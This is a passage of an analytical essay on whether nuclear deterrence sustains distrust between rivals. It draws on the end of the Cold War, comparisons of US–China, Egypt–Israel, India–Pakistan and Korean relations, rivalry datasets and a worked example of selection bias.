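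Many people believe that Gorbachev made concessions because he had to. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000), in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, argue that the Soviet Union was falling behind its rivals and was under much greater economic pressure in the 1980s than earlier scholars had realised. Changes in how companies organised production around the world gave it a further reason to seek better relations with the West. They think the new ideas of Gorbachev's circle were largely a response to these pressures. They pay particular attention to conservative officials, who disliked the new ideas but faced the same economic facts.

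In a separate article, Wohlforth points out that Moscow was already reluctant to use force during the Polish crisis of 1980–81, well before Gorbachev came to power. He regards appeasement of the stronger superpower as what realist theories would predict from a declining state. Some Soviet leaders also felt military pressure directly. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the historian Sarah Paine quotes Gorbachev telling his colleagues that the Americans were using Soviet fear of the US missile defence programme "to exhaust us".

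Economic decline made retrenchment attractive, but it does not explain the timing well. The Soviet economy had been stagnating since the 1970s and Reagan's build-up was well under way by November 1983, yet that month the Soviet delegation walked out of arms talks. The large concessions came only under Gorbachev. The decline was also not simply a result of deterrence. The cost of the arms race made it worse, but central planning would have performed badly even if NATO had spent much less on weapons.

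This explanation also creates a difficulty for Kydd's. If any Soviet leader would have had to retreat, the retreat revealed little about Gorbachev's intentions. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the Soviet leader is hostile, and that a benign leader would withdraw troops with a probability of 90 per cent. If a hostile leader would withdraw them with a probability of 10 per cent, seeing a withdrawal should lower the observer's estimate that the leader is hostile to 10 per cent. If economic weakness raises the hostile leader's probability of withdrawing to 60 per cent, the estimate should fall only to 40 per cent.

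But a retreat can make a rival less dangerous even if it proves nothing about the rival's motives. Once the Soviet Union had lost its forward bases in Eastern Europe, any Soviet leader would have found it very hard to invade the West. Some of the relief in Western capitals in 1990 probably came from this rather than from greater trust. Gorbachev's decision to give up the bases still needs explaining, because a declining empire can also fight to keep what it has.

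The three readings are partly compatible. Economic weakness gave Soviet leaders a reason to end the rivalry, and Gorbachev's choices made it believable that they meant to. Earlier weapons and threats had given each side more reason to distrust the other. Under all three readings, the rivalry could end without either country first giving up its deterrent.

### Four other rivalries

The Cold War might be unusual, so it helps to compare it with other rivalries. In *The rise and fall of the Cold War in comparative perspective*, Lebow (1999) divides reconciliation into stages. The risk of war falls first. Trade and other contacts may then grow while serious disputes remain. A few pairs of states, such as France and Germany, eventually form what the political scientist Karl Deutsch called a security community, in which war is almost unthinkable. States can stop at any stage or return to an earlier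 one.

| Rivalry | Did deterrence continue? | What changed first | Did the improvement last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China, 1968–72 | Yes | Both came to worry more about the Soviet Union | For several decades, but they are rivals again |
| Egypt and Israel, 1973–79 | Yes, with their armies further apart | A war ended the stalemate, and Egypt turned to the United States | The peace has lasted, but relations remain cold |
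| India and Pakistan since 1998 | Yes | Leaders opened talks several times | No |
| North and South Korea | Yes | Leaders changed policy, usually in Seoul | No |

Chinese and Soviet troops fought over an island in the Ussuri River in March 1969, and Chinese leaders began to fear a larger Soviet attack. The United States relaxed some trade and travel restrictions that summer and later ended its regular naval patrols of the Taiwan Strait. President Richard Nixon visited Beijing in February 1972. The two governments set aside their dispute over Taiwan without resolving it, and Washington kept its alliance with the island for several more years. Neither government needed to trust the other much, because each saw the Soviet Union as a more dangerous enemy. That shared enemy disappeared when the Soviet Union collapsed. Lebow classed the relationship in 1999 as one that might deepen, stall or slip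 back towards confrontation, and it has since moved much closer to confrontation.

Egypt attacked Israel in October 1973 although President Anwar Sadat knew that Israel was stronger and would fight. Lebow and Stein explain that he was under great pressure at home to recover the Sinai peninsula and had lost hope in diplomacy. Israel had bought a new generation of fighters and bombers to strengthen its deterrent. Sadat concluded that the military balance would only get worse for Egypt, so he attacked sooner. As in Cuba, an attempt to reinforce deterrence helped provoke a desperate opponent.

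Egypt and Israel made peace within six years of the 1973 war. Sadat flew to Jerusalem in November 1977, the two governments signed a treaty in March 1979, and Israel finished withdrawing from Sinai in 1982. Both kept large armies, and Israel kept its unacknowledged nuclear weapons. The treaty removed Egypt's main reason for war and put distance between the armies, which made a surprise attack harder.

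Lebow thought Egypt and Israel had stalled at the first stage, with little trade, few tourists and a hostile Egyptian press. He feared that an Islamist government in Cairo might make war conceivable again. Mohamed Morsi of the Muslim Brotherhood became president in 2012 but kept the treaty, which has also survived the war in Gaza that began in October 2023. Egypt and Israel show that a stable peace can exist despite a great deal of distrust. Deterrence may have contributed to the distrust, but Israel's conflict with the Palestinians is a more obvious cause.

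India and Pakistan had fought three wars before both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. In February 1999 their prime ministers signed a declaration in Lahore promising to reduce the risk of nuclear war. Within months Pakistani troops had crossed the line of control in Kashmir and started the Kargil war. A ceasefire in 2003 led to several years of talks, including secret negotiations over Kashmir, until militants from Pakistan attacked Mumbai in November 2008. In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, mostly tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. India struck targets in Pakistan on 7 May, and the two countries exchanged missile, drone and artillery fire until a ceasefire on 10 May.

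Some strategists think nuclear weapons encourage this pattern. According to the stability–instability paradox, states confident that nobody will start a nuclear war may feel freer to use violence at lower levels. A government might then support militants against its neighbour, believing the neighbour would not dare respond with a full invasion. If this happened in South Asia, deterrence prolonged distrust by limiting retaliation for the conduct that caused it. But Pakistan also sent irregular fighters into Kashmir in 1947 and 1965, when neither country had nuclear weapons. India's air strikes in 2019 and 2025 also suggest that nuclear weapons have become a less reliable protection against retaliation.

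The two Koreas have deterred each other since the armistice of 1953. North Korea has artillery within range of Seoul and has tested nuclear weapons since 2006. South Korea has a strong army and an alliance with the United States. Relations have improved several times, most notably after the leaders' summits of 2000 and 2018. South Korean companies employed tens of thousands of North Koreans at an industrial park in Kaesong, which Seoul closed in 2016 after a nuclear test and a rocket launch. Under a 2018 military agreement, the two sides demolished guard posts and banned exercises near the border.

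By June 2024 both Koreas had abandoned that agreement. Kim Jong Un had also given up the North's long-standing aim of peaceful unification and called the South an enemy state. South Korea's president Lee Jae-myung, who took office in June 2025, stopped loudspeaker broadcasts across the border and offered to restore the agreement step by step. Kim said that September that he would never sit down with the South. Deterrence alone is unlikely to explain this. A prosperous, democratic Korea next door threatens Kim's rule even if it never invades, so he has reasons to keep his people hostile to it.

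### What research on many rivalries has found

Political scientists have compiled datasets of rivalries to look beyond individual cases. Paul Diehl and Gary Goertz define an enduring rivalry mainly by how often two states clash, requiring at least six militarised disputes (threats, displays or uses of force) over about twenty years. They counted 63 such rivalries between 1816 and 1992. William Thompson instead defines rivalry by whether each government regarded the other as a threatening competitor and an enemy.

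Thompson's definition, which is based on perceptions, is closer to distrust than a definition based on disputes. If researchers count a rivalry as over after ten or fifteen years without a dispute, Egypt and Israel cease to be rivals, whatever their governments think of each other. A deterrent that prevented every clash would therefore appear to have ended the rivalry, even if the hostility remained. Under Thompson's definition, the rivalry could continue through decades of peace.

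The definitions also affect how long rivalries seem to last. A rivalry must last about twenty years to count as enduring, so the average must be longer. The Cold War lasted about 45 years, and the rivalries between India and Pakistan and between the two Koreas have each lasted more than 75.

Goertz and Diehl found that enduring rivalries usually begin and end near a political shock, such as a world war, a civil war or a major change in the distribution of power. They thought a shock was close to necessary but far from sufficient. The end of the Cold War and the Sino-Soviet clashes of 1969 fit this pattern. However, shocks are so common that the timing may be coincidental. If four-fifths of all years fall within a decade of a shock, about four-fifths of rivalries would end near one by chance. The finding still suggests that deterrence is seldom the only thing sustaining a rivalry, since rivalries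 can end suddenly even though weapons change slowly.

Statistics provide very little evidence about whether nuclear weapons make rivalries longer. Only a handful of rivalries have had nuclear weapons on both sides, so reclassifying one or two could reverse the result. These rivalries have also turned out differently. India and Pakistan are still enemies. The Soviet Union and China, which fought in 1969 when both had nuclear weapons, restored normal relations in 1989, and Russia and China are now close partners.

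Comparing the average lengths of nuclear and non-nuclear rivalries would also mislead, because a rivalry has to last for some time before both sides can build nuclear weapons. Suppose that five rivalries last 10 years and five last 50, and that any pair still hostile after 20 years acquires nuclear weapons. The nuclear rivalries will have lasted 50 years on average and the others 10, even if the weapons had no effect.

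Lebow also points out that scholars of deterrence often use different lists of cases and different rules for classifying them, which makes their results hard to compare.

### The selection problem

Governments aim deterrents mainly at states they already distrust, so comparing pairs of states with and without deterrence can greatly overstate its effect on distrust. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 pairs of states are initially hostile, and that deterrence is common among these pairs and rare among the rest. After twenty years, half of the initially hostile pairs and 5 per cent of the others distrust each other, whether or not they practise deterrence. Distrust would then be more common among pairs that practise deterrence, even though deterrence had no effect on it.

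| | Pairs that practise deterrence | Pairs that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile at the start | 180 | 20 |
| Not hostile at the start | 80 | 720 |
| Distrustful after twenty years | 94 (36%) | 46 (6%) |

In this example, deterrence would appear to make lasting distrust about six times as likely, even though it has no effect. A researcher could avoid this error by looking only at pairs that were hostile at the start, because half of them remain distrustful with or without deterrence. But nobody can measure initial hostility precisely, and governments often know things about their rivals that datasets omit.

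A study of only those countries that deter each other today would also leave out rivalries that have ended. France and Germany once prepared constantly for war with each other, and Argentina and Brazil had competing nuclear programmes until they opened them to mutual inspection in 1991. Neither pair would be included. The relationships that remained would all be unfriendly, because governments tend to stop aiming threats at countries they have come to trust.

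Studying one rivalry over time avoids some of these problems. Researchers can compare relations between India and Pakistan before and after 1998, and trace how Soviet plans for Cuba changed from one American measure to the next. But many other things change too. Pakistan had a military coup in 1999, for example, and the United States invaded Afghanistan in 2001, so differences in the relationship after 1998 cannot all be due to the bomb.

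### The two claims and the return of US–Russian hostility

The end of the Cold War refutes the strict form of the claim that deterrence prevents a relationship from changing. American leaders thought very differently about Soviet intentions in 1990 than in 1983, even though both countries could still destroy each other. The Soviet Union and China also mended their relations without disarming. Egypt and Israel made peace, though it is less clear that either came to trust the other.

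No pair of rivals in these cases has become real friends while deterring each other. But the claim that rivals cannot do so is almost true by definition, since two states that regarded war as unthinkable would have no reason to keep threatening each other. Showing that deterrence was the obstacle would require cases in which the rivals could otherwise have become friends. India and Pakistan, however, still have to settle Kashmir, and the Koreas have rival claims to represent one nation.

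The cases give some support to the claim that deterrence perpetuates distrust. This support comes mainly from Cuba in 1962 and Egypt in 1973, where military measures that one side considered defensive alarmed the other. The cases don't show that deterrence was the main source of distrust in any of the five rivalries, or that distrust would have disappeared without it.

The later history of the United States and Russia makes the Cold War a less comforting example. In 1994 the two countries agreed to stop aiming their missiles at each other, although they could restore the old targets within minutes. They quarrelled over NATO's expansion, its bombing of Serbia in 1999 and American missile defences. Russia went to war with Georgia in 2008 and annexed Crimea in 2014. The United States left the INF Treaty in August 2019, saying that Russia had deployed a missile the treaty banned. Russia launched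 a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and New START expired in 2026.

Critics can argue that the two countries never fully made peace because they kept planning to destroy each other. Because the arsenals survived, both governments still employed people to think about the other as an enemy, and American missile defences alarmed Moscow partly because it still relied on being able to retaliate. If the critics are right, deterrence allowed the relationship to improve but made the improvement easier to reverse.

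Germany's experience suggests that the weapons were not the main cause. It has no nuclear weapons of its own, cut its army by more than half after reunification, and bought large amounts of Russian gas in the hope that trade would keep the peace, but its relations with Russia still collapsed. The comparison is imperfect, because Germany belongs to NATO and has American nuclear bombs on its soil. Ukraine belonged to no alliance and had returned the Soviet warheads on its territory to Russia by 1996. Moscow had always controlled the codes, so Ukraine may never have had a usable deterrent, but the lack of one did not reassure Russia enough to prevent an attack.
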